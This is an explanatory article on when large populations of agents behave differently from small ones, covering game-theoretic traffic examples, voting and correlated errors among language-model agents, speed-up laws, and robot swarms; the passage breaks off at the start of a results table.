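# When do very large populations of agents behave differently from small ones? Multi-agent and many-agent systems

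## What is meant by many agents rather than several?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that affect one another. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Examples of multi-agent systems include traffic, markets, ant colonies and teams of language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. The number of agents is the population size, usually written N. Researchers loosely call a system "multi-agent" when N is small and "many-agent" when it is large. Adding agents can improve a group's answers or speed up its work, but it can also weaken each member's incentive to contribute, and sometimes it changes very little.

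The basic vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) applies it to drivers choosing a route. In its example, 4,000 drivers travel from A to B, each through either C or D. The narrow road from A to C takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the wide road from C to B takes 45 minutes however many cars there are. The route through D has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

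A driver's strategy in this game is a route. In games with many rounds, a strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a function that gives every possible action a probability in every state of the environment. A payoff is what an agent gets from the outcome, and a commuter's payoff is higher when the journey is shorter. Suppose 3,000 drivers go through C and 1,000 through D. Their journeys take 75 and 55 minutes respectively (Nowé, *Selfish routing*, 2012), so a driver who moves from C to D saves about 20 minutes. When 2,000 drivers use each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes and no one gains by switching, because a driver who switched would become the 2,001st car on the other narrow road and take 65.01 minutes.

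That even split is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it for any number of agents N above 1 and notes that a game may have more than one. The commuting game has a vast number of equilibria, because any 2,000 of the drivers could go through C. The definition doesn't require a large population, and four drivers could play the same game, so the meaning of "many" has to rest on something other than the definition of equilibrium.

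### Where the label came from

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses "multi-agent" for any system with more than one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the number of agents as ranging "from 2 to many" but gives no figure for where "many" begins.

Computer scientists started to want a separate word for large numbers of agents when their methods stopped working. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, 2004) put the limit for deliberative agents, those that reason about data, make plans and negotiate, at "at most a few dozen". Beyond that, coordinating them took too much communication and computation, and a designer had to divide the system into subgroups with limited interaction. The paper did not apply this limit to simple agents such as basic robots, which can grow in number without any change to their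 control programs.

The label "many-agent" appears in 2017, applied to much larger numbers of agents. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) is a simulation platform for "many-agent reinforcement learning", in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. It was designed for tasks with hundreds to millions of agents and could host a million on one server. Zheng and colleagues reported that other platforms at the time took no more than dozens. Weinan Zhang and Jun Wang, who had worked on *MAgent*, then worked with Yaodong Yang and colleagues on a learning method for large populations. Existing methods for finding equilibria could handle only "a handful of agents". The new method replaced each agent's interactions with all the others by its interaction with their average, the mean field. These papers helped establish "many-agent" as the name of a research problem.

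Papers differ on how many agents count as "many". *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the many-agent problem as an example of games with more than two agents, which would include games with three. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) reports experiments with up to a hundred. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) uses a different term, "massive-agent", for a game with hundreds of agents and at most about 2,000. For language-model agents, *MonoScale* (2026) calls 10 to 20 agents a "moderate scale", while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated societies of 25 agents, of over 10,000 and of up to a million. In OASIS, the simulation that reaches a million, some actions involve no language model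 and some agents are idle at any given time.

There is no agreed threshold. The figures vary because most of them record how many agents somebody's method or computer could handle in a given year. They give little indication of whether a population of that size behaves differently from a smaller one.

### Four things that can make a population "many"

"Many" is better defined by what might change as the number of agents, N, grows. At least four things might happen: the joint choices become too numerous to list, the links between pairs of agents multiply, each agent's influence becomes negligible, and random differences between agents average out.

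A joint choice specifies the action each agent takes. If each of N agents can choose from a set A of |A| actions, there are |A|^N joint choices, in Yang and Wang's notation. Ten drivers with two routes each have 1,024 joint choices, and a hundred drivers have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion joint choices a second would take 18 minutes for 40 drivers, but more than 36 years for 60. The number of options matters too. With ten options each, 18 agents would take about 32 years.

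When agents are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them doesn't change the result, only the number of agents making each choice matters, so there are far fewer cases to consider. In lecture notes from the University of Toronto, the 4,000 commuters have 2^4000 possible combinations of routes, a number with 1,205 digits, but treating the commuters as equivalent leaves only 4,001 ways to divide them between the routes. An example from He and colleagues is a small business in which each worker acts for itself, for the group, or for a balance of the two. If two of four workers act for themselves and two for the group, there are six ways to choose which two act for themselves, and all six have the same effect. With a hundred such workers, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint choices reduce to 5,151 sets of totals.

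The saving holds only if the rewards and what happens next do not depend on which agent took which action. An ambulance among the commuters would break this condition, because it would matter which driver was the ambulance's. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) relaxes the condition by sorting agents into types and counting within each type. This works when there are few types, but if every agent is its own type, the exponential growth returns.

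The number of possible links between agents grows more slowly than the number of joint choices. N agents have N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), a study of teams of language-model agents that write software, stresses that this formula counts possible links, not messages sent. If every agent talks mainly to one coordinator, the number of links grows roughly in line with N, so a thousand agents need about a thousand links, but the load falls on the coordinator. *MonoScale* predicts that in systems where one language model assigns tasks to the rest, the main bottleneck at hundreds or thousands of agents becomes the amount of text that the assigning model can take in at once. Some populations have no links in this sense, such as commuters, who affect each other through traffic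 and need not communicate.

The influence of one agent is easiest to see if the narrow roads widen in proportion to the population, N, so that an even split always takes 65 minutes. A driver who then switches routes adds 40/N minutes to his or her own journey, which is ten minutes with four drivers but an unnoticeable 0.6 seconds with 4,000. The effect never reaches zero, however large N is, so "negligible" has to mean too small to matter for some purpose.

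Random differences shrink too, but more slowly. Suppose each driver tosses a coin to choose a route. The share of drivers who go through C will typically differ from one half by 1/(2√N) (one standard deviation), which is 16 percentage points for 10 drivers and 0.8 for 4,000. Lerman and colleagues write that relative fluctuations usually fall as a system grows, so the average becomes a good description of any single run. Fluctuations can become large near a phase transition, the point at which a material switches from one state to another. In a multi-agent system that would require strong correlation between the agents' behaviour, which they think unlikely when agents are fairly independent. The averaging in the coin-toss example depends on the drivers choosing independently. If all 4,000 followed one navigation app that tossed a single coin, they would all take the same road.

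The table below sets the quantities side by side for drivers with two routes, on roads that widen with the population.

| | 10 drivers | 100 drivers | 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint choices | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| Possible totals, if drivers are interchangeable | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Possible pairwise links | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Links if one of them coordinates the rest | 9 | 99 | 999 |
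| Time lost by one driver who leaves the even split | 4 minutes | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Typical chance variation in the share on one route | 16 points | 5 points | 1.6 points |

These changes do not happen at the same population size. With 100 drivers, no computer could list every joint choice, yet coin-tossing still typically shifts the split by five cars, enough to add two minutes on the busier road. Lerman and colleagues cite work on how ants divide up tasks, in which a model that follows only averages agrees with an exact model that includes chance, even for groups as small as ten. Ten ants with two options each have only 1,024 joint choices, which a computer can list immediately. So ten ants can be "many" if the question is whether averages are accurate enough, but "few" if the aim is to work through every case. It makes more sense to call a system many-agent when its members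 are easier to describe together than one by one, which will depend on the question.

### What growth can do

None of these four changes guarantees that the population will behave differently. In the simplest case, growth changes nothing for the individual agent. If the town widens its narrow roads in proportion to the number of drivers, the equilibrium journey takes 65 minutes whether there are 40 drivers or 4 million.

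If the town leaves the roads alone, the equilibrium journey takes 45 + N/200 minutes, so 4,000 drivers need 65 minutes, 5,000 need 70 and 6,000 need 75. The change is gradual, with no jump at any particular N. Gradual change can also reverse direction. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight software tasks and counted tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Total tokens rose throughout, but tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents and then rose. They attribute the later rise to coordination, which is plausible, although their token counts do not separate coordination from the work itself. A team just past the lowest point is much like a team just before it, so the best team size is useful to know but does not mark a new kind of behaviour.

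The remaining possibility is a change of kind, and the classic statement of it comes from the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He argued that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity.

Anderson's main example is symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not favour one orientation over its mirror image, and the molecule turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and one made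 by a living organism keeps its spiral direction for good. The laws are still symmetrical, but the molecule stays in one of the two forms they allow. Physicists call this broken symmetry. In an article for the American Institute of Physics (1991), Anderson described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects "to abandon its own symmetry".

The example doesn't fully fit the essay's title. Ammonia, hydrogen phosphide and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms, so the slowdown between them comes from weight, and only the step to sugar adds atoms. Anderson's argument about atomic nuclei is closer to a claim about population size. He wrote that three, four or ten particles whirling around one another have no definite shape, and that a shape becomes exact only in the limit where the number of particles goes to infinity. Real nuclei merely approach that limit. Phase transitions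 are likewise mathematically sharp only in the infinite case.

Driving is a rough parallel. Either side of the road works equally well if everyone picks the same one. Three drivers on an otherwise empty island might keep left this month and switch to the right by accident the next. Millions of drivers will not switch by accident, though they also just want to avoid collisions. The critical size, if there is one, is the population size at which accidental switching gives way to a fixed convention, and knowing how three drivers behave would not be enough to find it.

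Anderson was careful about parallels like this one, writing that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in cultural and biological ones. He ended the essay with an exchange in 1920s Paris, in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. Anderson sided with Fitzgerald. A large population of agents could differ from a small one in kind or only in number, and it takes evidence from the particular system to tell which.

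## When do more agents give better answers?

The easiest effect of group size to measure is how often the group solves a problem. When every agent attempts the whole problem rather than a part of it, extra agents can help in two ways. If answers can be checked reliably, the group needs only one member to find the right one. Otherwise, it has to choose an answer by some other rule, usually a vote.

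### Search with a check

Suppose each agent has a probability p of finding the right answer and the agents work independently. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.01, 100 agents have a 63% chance of success and 500 have a 99% chance. Adding agents always raises this chance, even when each agent is very weak, but each new agent adds less than the one before.

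The check has to be good, though. Factorising a large number is an ideal case, because anyone can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. Suppose instead that the check lets through 1% of wrong answers. With p = 0.01, an agent produces a right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the check 0.99% of the time, so the first answer to pass is wrong about half the time. Adding agents makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't make the first one to pass more likely to be right.

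Adding agents also helps less when they tend to fail on the same problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how often at least one member of a team was right. Each team had up to 30 copies of one of 13 language models that anyone can download. The models had 3 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for 2026. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. If each agent independently had that chance on every problem, at least one of 30 would almost always be right, but at least one was right on only 54.4% of the problems.

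The gap arises because a model that is right 34% of the time has different chances on different problems. It nearly always solves some and never solves others, and making 30 attempts doesn't help with a problem it never solves. More copies can therefore raise the success rate only as far as the share of problems that the model at least sometimes solves.

### Voting without a check

The classic result on voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them right, and that each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. At p = 0.6, a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%.

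If p, the chance that each voter is right, is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a group of 101 only about 2%. But the 101 voters almost certainly include dozens with the right answer, so the group would almost certainly succeed if it could reliably check each answer.

When there are more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of agents choose it and the rest split evenly among seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10% and the right one wins easily in a large group. Some tasks have no clear right answer. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), the majority choice of a varied team of language-model agents on open-ended tasks won 49.6% of comparisons, about what chance would give. One suggested explanation is that Condorcet's condition, that each agent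 is right more than half the time, may not hold when "correct" is poorly defined.

### How many independent votes a group has

Voters who share the same information or training tend to be wrong together. The usual measure of this is the correlation ρ between two agents' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In a group of N, the share of members who are right has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With independent members it would be p(1 − p)/N. Matching the two gives the effective number of agents, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence:

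N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, 30 agents are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and 100 to about 4.8. N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, so no number of agents is equivalent to more than 5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same result in terms of variance, which falls towards p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero as agents are added. With p = 0.6, a majority of 30 independent voters is right about 86% of the time. At ρ = 0.2, a standard approximation puts that figure at about 67%, and an unlimited number of voters would reach only 68%.

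Copies of a language model can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. For example, a model might take a quiz in which half the questions are easy and half are hard, and be right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. Suppose it always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. Its average accuracy is 60%, as in Condorcet's example. But a large team of copies will vote correctly on nearly every easy question and wrongly on nearly every hard one, so it scores about 50%, less than a single copy. If the team could check answers perfectly instead of voting, it would score nearly 100%, because at least one copy would almost always find the right answer.

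In general, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič, a large team's vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often to that question. They used each model's spread of answers to predict the accuracy of its teams, with an average error of about half a percentage point. The correlation between copies averaged 0.78, and teams of 30 were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. Adding agents barely improved the accuracy of the vote, even though it kept raising the chance that at least one agent was right.

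| Questions | One agent right | At least one of 30 right | Change in the vote's accuracy from 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard (academic knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

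In the one model tested, making the output more random did not make the vote more accurate. The answers varied more, and they included a correct one more often, but the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

Numerical estimates follow a similar pattern. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the median guess of visitors to a fair was within 0.8% of an ox's true weight. Averaging works here because people's errors point in different directions and cancel, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. About 87% of the squared error came from a model's consistent bias on each question, so averaging more copies reduced the typical error by only about 6%. A team of five different models had a typical error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, against 1.80 for its best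 member. About a quarter of the reference answers looked implausible, but averaging more copies still helped little when the researchers excluded those questions.

### The Ringelmann law for language models

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, June 2026) proposed a law for the effective number of agents. The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard than they did alone. According to Bertalanič and Fortuna's fit to his data, eight people pulling together produced only a little more force than four pulling separately. Later psychologists attributed such losses to poor coordination and to people making less effort in a group. Bertalanič and Fortuna use only the shape of the curve and do not claim that language models make less effort.

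Their law starts from the formula for N_eff but allows the correlation to change with team size, as ρ = cN^(−β). The share of the team that counts is then:

R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here c sets how strong the correlation is and β sets how quickly it fades as the team grows. There are three regimes:

- If β is 0, the correlation never fades and N_eff can't rise above 1/c. They call this a hard ceiling.
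- If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c. At β = 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents.
- If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to the team.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Teams of 1 to 30 agents answered 724 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard, 1,017 arithmetic problems from GSM-Hard and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. In a debate, agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's, and the most common final answer became the team's answer.

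Two control conditions separated the effect of other agents from the effect of trying again. In "self-correction", each agent reread only its own earlier answer. In "noise", it read answers that other agents had given to different questions. A third comparison took a vote on the first answers, with no revision. The researchers measured N_eff by the variety of a team's answers, which ranges from 1 when all the answers are the same to N when they are all different.

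After a debate on MMLU-Hard, 30 agents had an N_eff of 1.12, so their answers were hardly more varied than one agent's. The debate didn't cause this. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the agents' first answers already scored 0.97, and the score fell slightly to 0.94 after the debate. Four-option questions also limit the number of different answers to four, but 1.12 is far below that limit.

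Debate made more difference on GSM-Hard, where an answer can be any number. N_eff for 30 agents was 1.79 after a debate, 6.10 after self-correction and 6.44 with noise. Without debate, N_eff grew slowly as agents were added (β of about 0.25), but when agents read one another's answers, it reached a hard ceiling. This loss of variety reduced accuracy only slightly, because most of the variety was in wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead calculated N_eff from whether agents were right on the same problems, it had a ceiling below 1.5 in all three conditions.

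A single first attempt at GSM-Hard was right 10% of the time, compared with 26.4% for 30 debating agents and 28.2% for 30 self-correcting ones. Most of the gain therefore came from revising. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so agents could use their own reasoning only when they revised. The pattern was the same in the September experiments on GSM8K, where revision added 26.5 points when agents read one other agent's response and 26.6 points when they read 29.

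To explain why debate produces a ceiling, Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that an agent in the minority has a fixed chance of switching each time it reads an answer that agrees with the majority. Disagreement then shrinks by a constant factor per answer read, whatever the size of the team. Reading one agent's answer in each of six rounds should therefore have the same effect as reading two in each of three. The data roughly fit this prediction, with levels of agreement usually differing by about 0.04 between arrangements like these.

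The switching improved individual answers but also produced unanimous mistakes. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and 0.5% from right to wrong. On GPQA, 30 agents were unanimous on 76% of questions after debating, and unanimously wrong on 48% of all questions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of which confidently agreed on false claims. How the agents were connected was a poor predictor of the group's final position.

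Results from small teams predicted those from larger teams fairly well. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c and β from teams of two, three and five, then predicted N_eff for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12% for the three main models. A simpler version with a constant correlation did nearly as well, with errors of 7% to 14%, so β is useful mainly where there is no hard ceiling. For teams that mixed the three models, the error was 27%.

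Mixing models raised the ceiling on effective agents in all three tasks, from an estimated 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard. β stayed at zero, so the ceiling moved up but did not disappear, although the paper describes this as escaping the hard ceiling. Accuracy didn't always improve. Thirty debating agents scored 57.9% on MMLU-Hard when all were Qwen and 44.5% when the team was mixed, although the mixed teams answered only 200 of the questions. On GSM-Hard the mixed team did better, at 32.0% against 26.4%.

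In their September study, Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for the best combination of five models. The one they found scored 83.2%, 22 points above its members' average but below the 86.8% its strongest member scored alone. A weak model can make different errors from the others and still reduce the group's accuracy if all votes count equally.

### Can a larger team do worse?

Extra agents don't help once performance reaches a ceiling, and Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that they can also make answers worse. Their agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Teams had one to eight members, all running the same model with different personalities. Teams using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only got worse as they grew. For the 70- and 72-billion-parameter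 models, Li and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which accuracy rises to a peak at a small team size and then falls.

The evidence that accuracy falls as teams grow is stronger than the evidence that it rises first. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy in formal logic fell from 58.8% with one agent to 25.5% with eight. In philosophy it was 94.1% with one agent, 60.8% with four and 74.5% with eight. The inverted U is meant to apply only to "sufficiently driven" systems, and the definition of that term partly guarantees the rise because it requires at least two team sizes to do as well as a single agent. The samples were also small, with 17 questions per subject, each asked three times. In one test of abstract algebra, accuracy peaked at four agents, which gave only four more correct answers out of 51 than eight agents did.

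To test whether longer conversations caused the fall, Li and colleagues added filler text so that every team size had the same amount to read. Performance still peaked and then fell. They also tried AutoGen, a framework in which agents debate more freely. It scored 75% in abstract algebra with four and five agents, but 50% with six.

One of their transcripts shows how a discussion can go wrong. Three agents had to find every number from 0 to 4 that makes a polynomial equal zero modulo 5. They correctly found 0. One agent then made a mistake when checking 2, nobody corrected it, and nobody checked 3 or 4. By the third round they were discussing a different polynomial, and they missed the other solution, 4.

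Adding agents seems to reduce accuracy less in teams that vote. In the September study, going from 5 to 30 agents after two rounds of revision significantly lowered accuracy for six of the 13 models, raised it for three and made no clear difference for four. The largest average fall was three points. Voting probably helps because one agent's mistake affects one vote, whereas in a single running conversation every other agent reads it.

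Some tasks call for many different answers. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. They held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas for each topic. As groups grew from three agents to seven, this number rose, but the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

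Those ratios imply a total of about 3.1 distinct ideas with three agents and 3.3 with seven. Each discussion produced one proposal regardless of group size, so the number of ideas per agent falls mostly because a nearly constant total is divided by more agents. Even so, more than doubling the number of agents added few ideas. The make-up of the group mattered more than its size. Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08 for diversity, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, but DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the proposals.

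### Do the findings apply to the strongest models?

Most of this evidence comes from models far behind the best of late 2026, and it is mixed on what happens as models improve. In the June study, copies of larger and more capable models agreed with each other more. On GSM-Hard, 30 debating copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had an N_eff of 1.24, compared with 1.79 for the version with 7 billion. Five copies of a model that reasons at length before answering had an N_eff of 1.02 on MMLU-Hard, where one copy alone scored 87.2%.

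Bertalanič and Fortuna expect teams of this kind to be almost useless for the strongest models, but they did not test this. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger Google model, only as a single agent, reasoning that their law already predicted how a team would perform. The single agent scored 97.0% on MMLU-Hard, 80.6% on GSM-Hard and 88.9% on GPQA. At 97%, a team can add little, and copies that are nearly always right will naturally agree. This agreement is a problem only on the questions the model gets wrong.

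Other results suggest that better reasoning can make voting more useful. The two most accurate of the 13 models in the September study reasoned before answering, and their copies were less correlated (0.66) than those of the other models (0.81). Increasing the number of agents from one to 30 raised the voting accuracy of these two models by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Choosing the answer that different models agreed on worked better than taking the most common of the 12 on all seven sets of questions, with gains of half a point to 20 points.

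The formulas for search and voting apply to any model, but the values of p, ρ, c and β have to be measured for each model and task. A large team helps most on a problem that a strong model solves one time in a hundred and whose answers can be checked reliably. None of these experiments tested that case with the strongest models.

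## When does splitting work among more agents pay off?

When agents divide a job instead of each attempting all of it, the main potential gain is speed. The usual measure is the speed-up, which is the work N agents finish in an hour divided by the work one agent finishes in an hour. A speed-up of N means that every extra agent adds as much as the first. Teams usually fall short of that because some work can't be divided and agents have to coordinate.

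### Three laws of speed-up

Amdahl's law deals with work that can't be divided. It carries the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although, as Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, point out, Amdahl's paper of 1967 contained no equation and others wrote it down later:

S(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1))

Here a is the share of a single agent's time spent on steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours can't be shared, so a is 0.05. A hundred agents still need those 5 hours, plus a hundredth of the other 95. They finish in just under 6 hours, a speed-up of 16.8. No team can finish in less than 5 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 20.

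John Gustafson replied in 1988 that larger teams take on larger jobs. In his version, the hundred agents also work for 100 hours, spending 5 on the steps that can't be shared and 95 working in parallel. One agent would need 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 hours to do the same work, so the speed-up is about 95. For N agents that spend a fraction a of their time on steps that can't be shared, the speed-up is N − a(N − 1), which grows without limit as N increases.

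The two laws are consistent. In the larger job, the 5 hours are only about 0.05% of the time a single agent would need, and with a at 0.0005 rather than 0.05, Amdahl's formula also gives 95. The laws differ in whether the job or the time spent on it stays fixed as the team grows. The benefit of adding agents to a real project depends on whether the part that can't be divided grows along with the rest.

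Neither law allows for a team that gets slower as it grows. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law (1993) does, by adding a second cost:

S(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

In this version, a represents time lost waiting for shared resources, and b represents time spent keeping agents consistent with one another. The b term grows roughly with the square of N, like the number of possible pairs of agents. If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's.

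| Agents | Amdahl (a = 0.05) | Gustafson (a = 0.05) | Gunther (a = 0.05, b = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 42 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 190 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 1.8 |

With these values, b is a hundred times smaller than a and has little effect on ten agents. But the speed-up peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), which is about 44 agents, and by 200 it is lower than it was with ten. It falls back to 1 at N = (1 − a)/b, so 1,900 agents would work no faster than one. Because of the square root, doubling the best team size requires cutting b to a quarter of its value.

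These formulas describe the shape of a curve but don't explain where a and b come from. Gunther offered a partial explanation using a factory in which many machines share one repairman. Once the repairman is always busy, adding machines doesn't increase output, which gives Amdahl's curve. To make output fall, Gunther had to assume that each repair takes longer as the queue lengthens. Hamann and Reina object that this assumes the decline it is meant to explain.

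### Robots that share a floor

Hamann and Reina instead model what each member of a group is doing. Each robot in their model is working alone, interacting with others, or stuck. Two lone robots that meet start to interact, and a lone robot that meets an interacting one joins the interaction. Interactions end after a while, but interacting robots can also block one another and become stuck. The model uses equations based on these encounters to calculate the number of robots in each state, and the group's output depends on how many are working alone or interacting.

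If robots never get stuck and only those working alone produce anything, one setting of the model gives Amdahl's curve, where a is the rate at which interacting robots draw in others divided by the rate at which interactions end. If robots can get stuck, a further simplification gives a formula very close to Gunther's, with b equal to a². The best group size is then 1/a, or 20 robots when a is 0.05. Halving the length of each interaction halves a, which doubles the best group size.

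Foraging simulations, in which robots collect scattered items and bring them to one place, show the two kinds of limit separately. In results that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2006, when the simulated robots could pass through one another, output rose and then levelled off because the items ran out. When the robots had solid bodies, output levelled off and then fell steeply. With group sizes rescaled to run from 1 to 100, output in the solid-body case stopped rising at about 20 and dropped between about 24 and 60. Hamann and Reina fitted their model closely to both curves, but it has seven adjustable rates, so a good fit to a few dozen points is fairly weak evidence for it.

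Interference depends on how crowded the floor is, not just on the number of robots, so a warehouse with twice the floor space could probably take about twice as many robots before output fell.

Single runs can also differ widely from the average. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated three tasks many times at each group size. In one, where robots pushed objects towards a goal, groups of about six did best. With ten or more robots, some runs delivered nearly everything and others jammed, with few in between.

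The same thing happened in a simulated warehouse modelled on a system that a German company was developing, in which robots carry bags along overhead rails. Throughput rose in proportion to the number of robots sent out, up to about 10,000 an hour. Around that rate, throughput fell to almost nothing in some of the 96 runs and stayed at full speed in others, and at higher rates it collapsed in every run. A manager who went slightly past the peak in these simulations would be more likely to lose nothing or nearly everything than the small amount suggested by a smooth curve of average output, like Gunther's. Kuckling and colleagues speculate that real systems tuned for peak output may run well for a long time before they jam.

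Adding robots can also improve performance more than proportionally. Three robots that link together can cross a gap that none of them could cross alone, because together they have more grip and a longer base. Some sticks take two robots to pull out of the ground. When one robot can't do a task but two can, the speed-up from adding the second is infinite, so speed-up is no longer a useful measure.

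Computer scientists long doubted that processors could produce better-than-proportional gains. One processor can imitate N processors by doing their work in turn, so if N processors finish more than N times faster, the single processor must have been using a poor method. Hamann and Reina answer that this imitation ignores physical limits. A processor usually comes with a small store of fast memory, and with enough processors, the combined store can hold everything the task needs, so none of them has to fetch data from slower memory. They conclude that better-than-proportional gains are possible if each new unit adds several kinds of resource, such as computing power and memory, but not if it adds only one. The job also has to stay the same size as units are added. For example, no team of robots could cross a gap that widened with every robot added.

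Their model gives a numerical example of this. If only lone robots produce anything, output rises and then falls as the group grows. With the same encounter rates, output grows faster than the group for a while if interacting robots are eight times as productive as lone ones. So the number of encounters doesn't determine whether a larger group is worthwhile, because an encounter can either delay work or contribute to it.

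The third task that Kuckling and colleagues simulated had both effects. The robots had to reach a light, but each could sense only whether its view of the light was clear, not where the light was. Robots with a clear view kept further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, which pushed the whole group towards the light. Very small groups made no progress. Speed rose with group size up to about 15 robots. From that size on, some groups spent so much time avoiding collisions that they barely moved.

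### Language-model teams on a fixed budget

Language-model agents that work together have to read one another's messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, revised 2026), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested whether a team does better than one agent given the same resources. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising the work and six sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets of tasks were run, which left 260 of the 270 possible configurations.

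The five arrangements, or architectures, were:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a final step joined together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which one agent gave out the work and checked the results;
- a decentralised team, in which agents debated with one another;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the others.

Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools and a matched compute budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out Gustafson's case, in which a larger team takes on more work.

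| Task | Success rate of one agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
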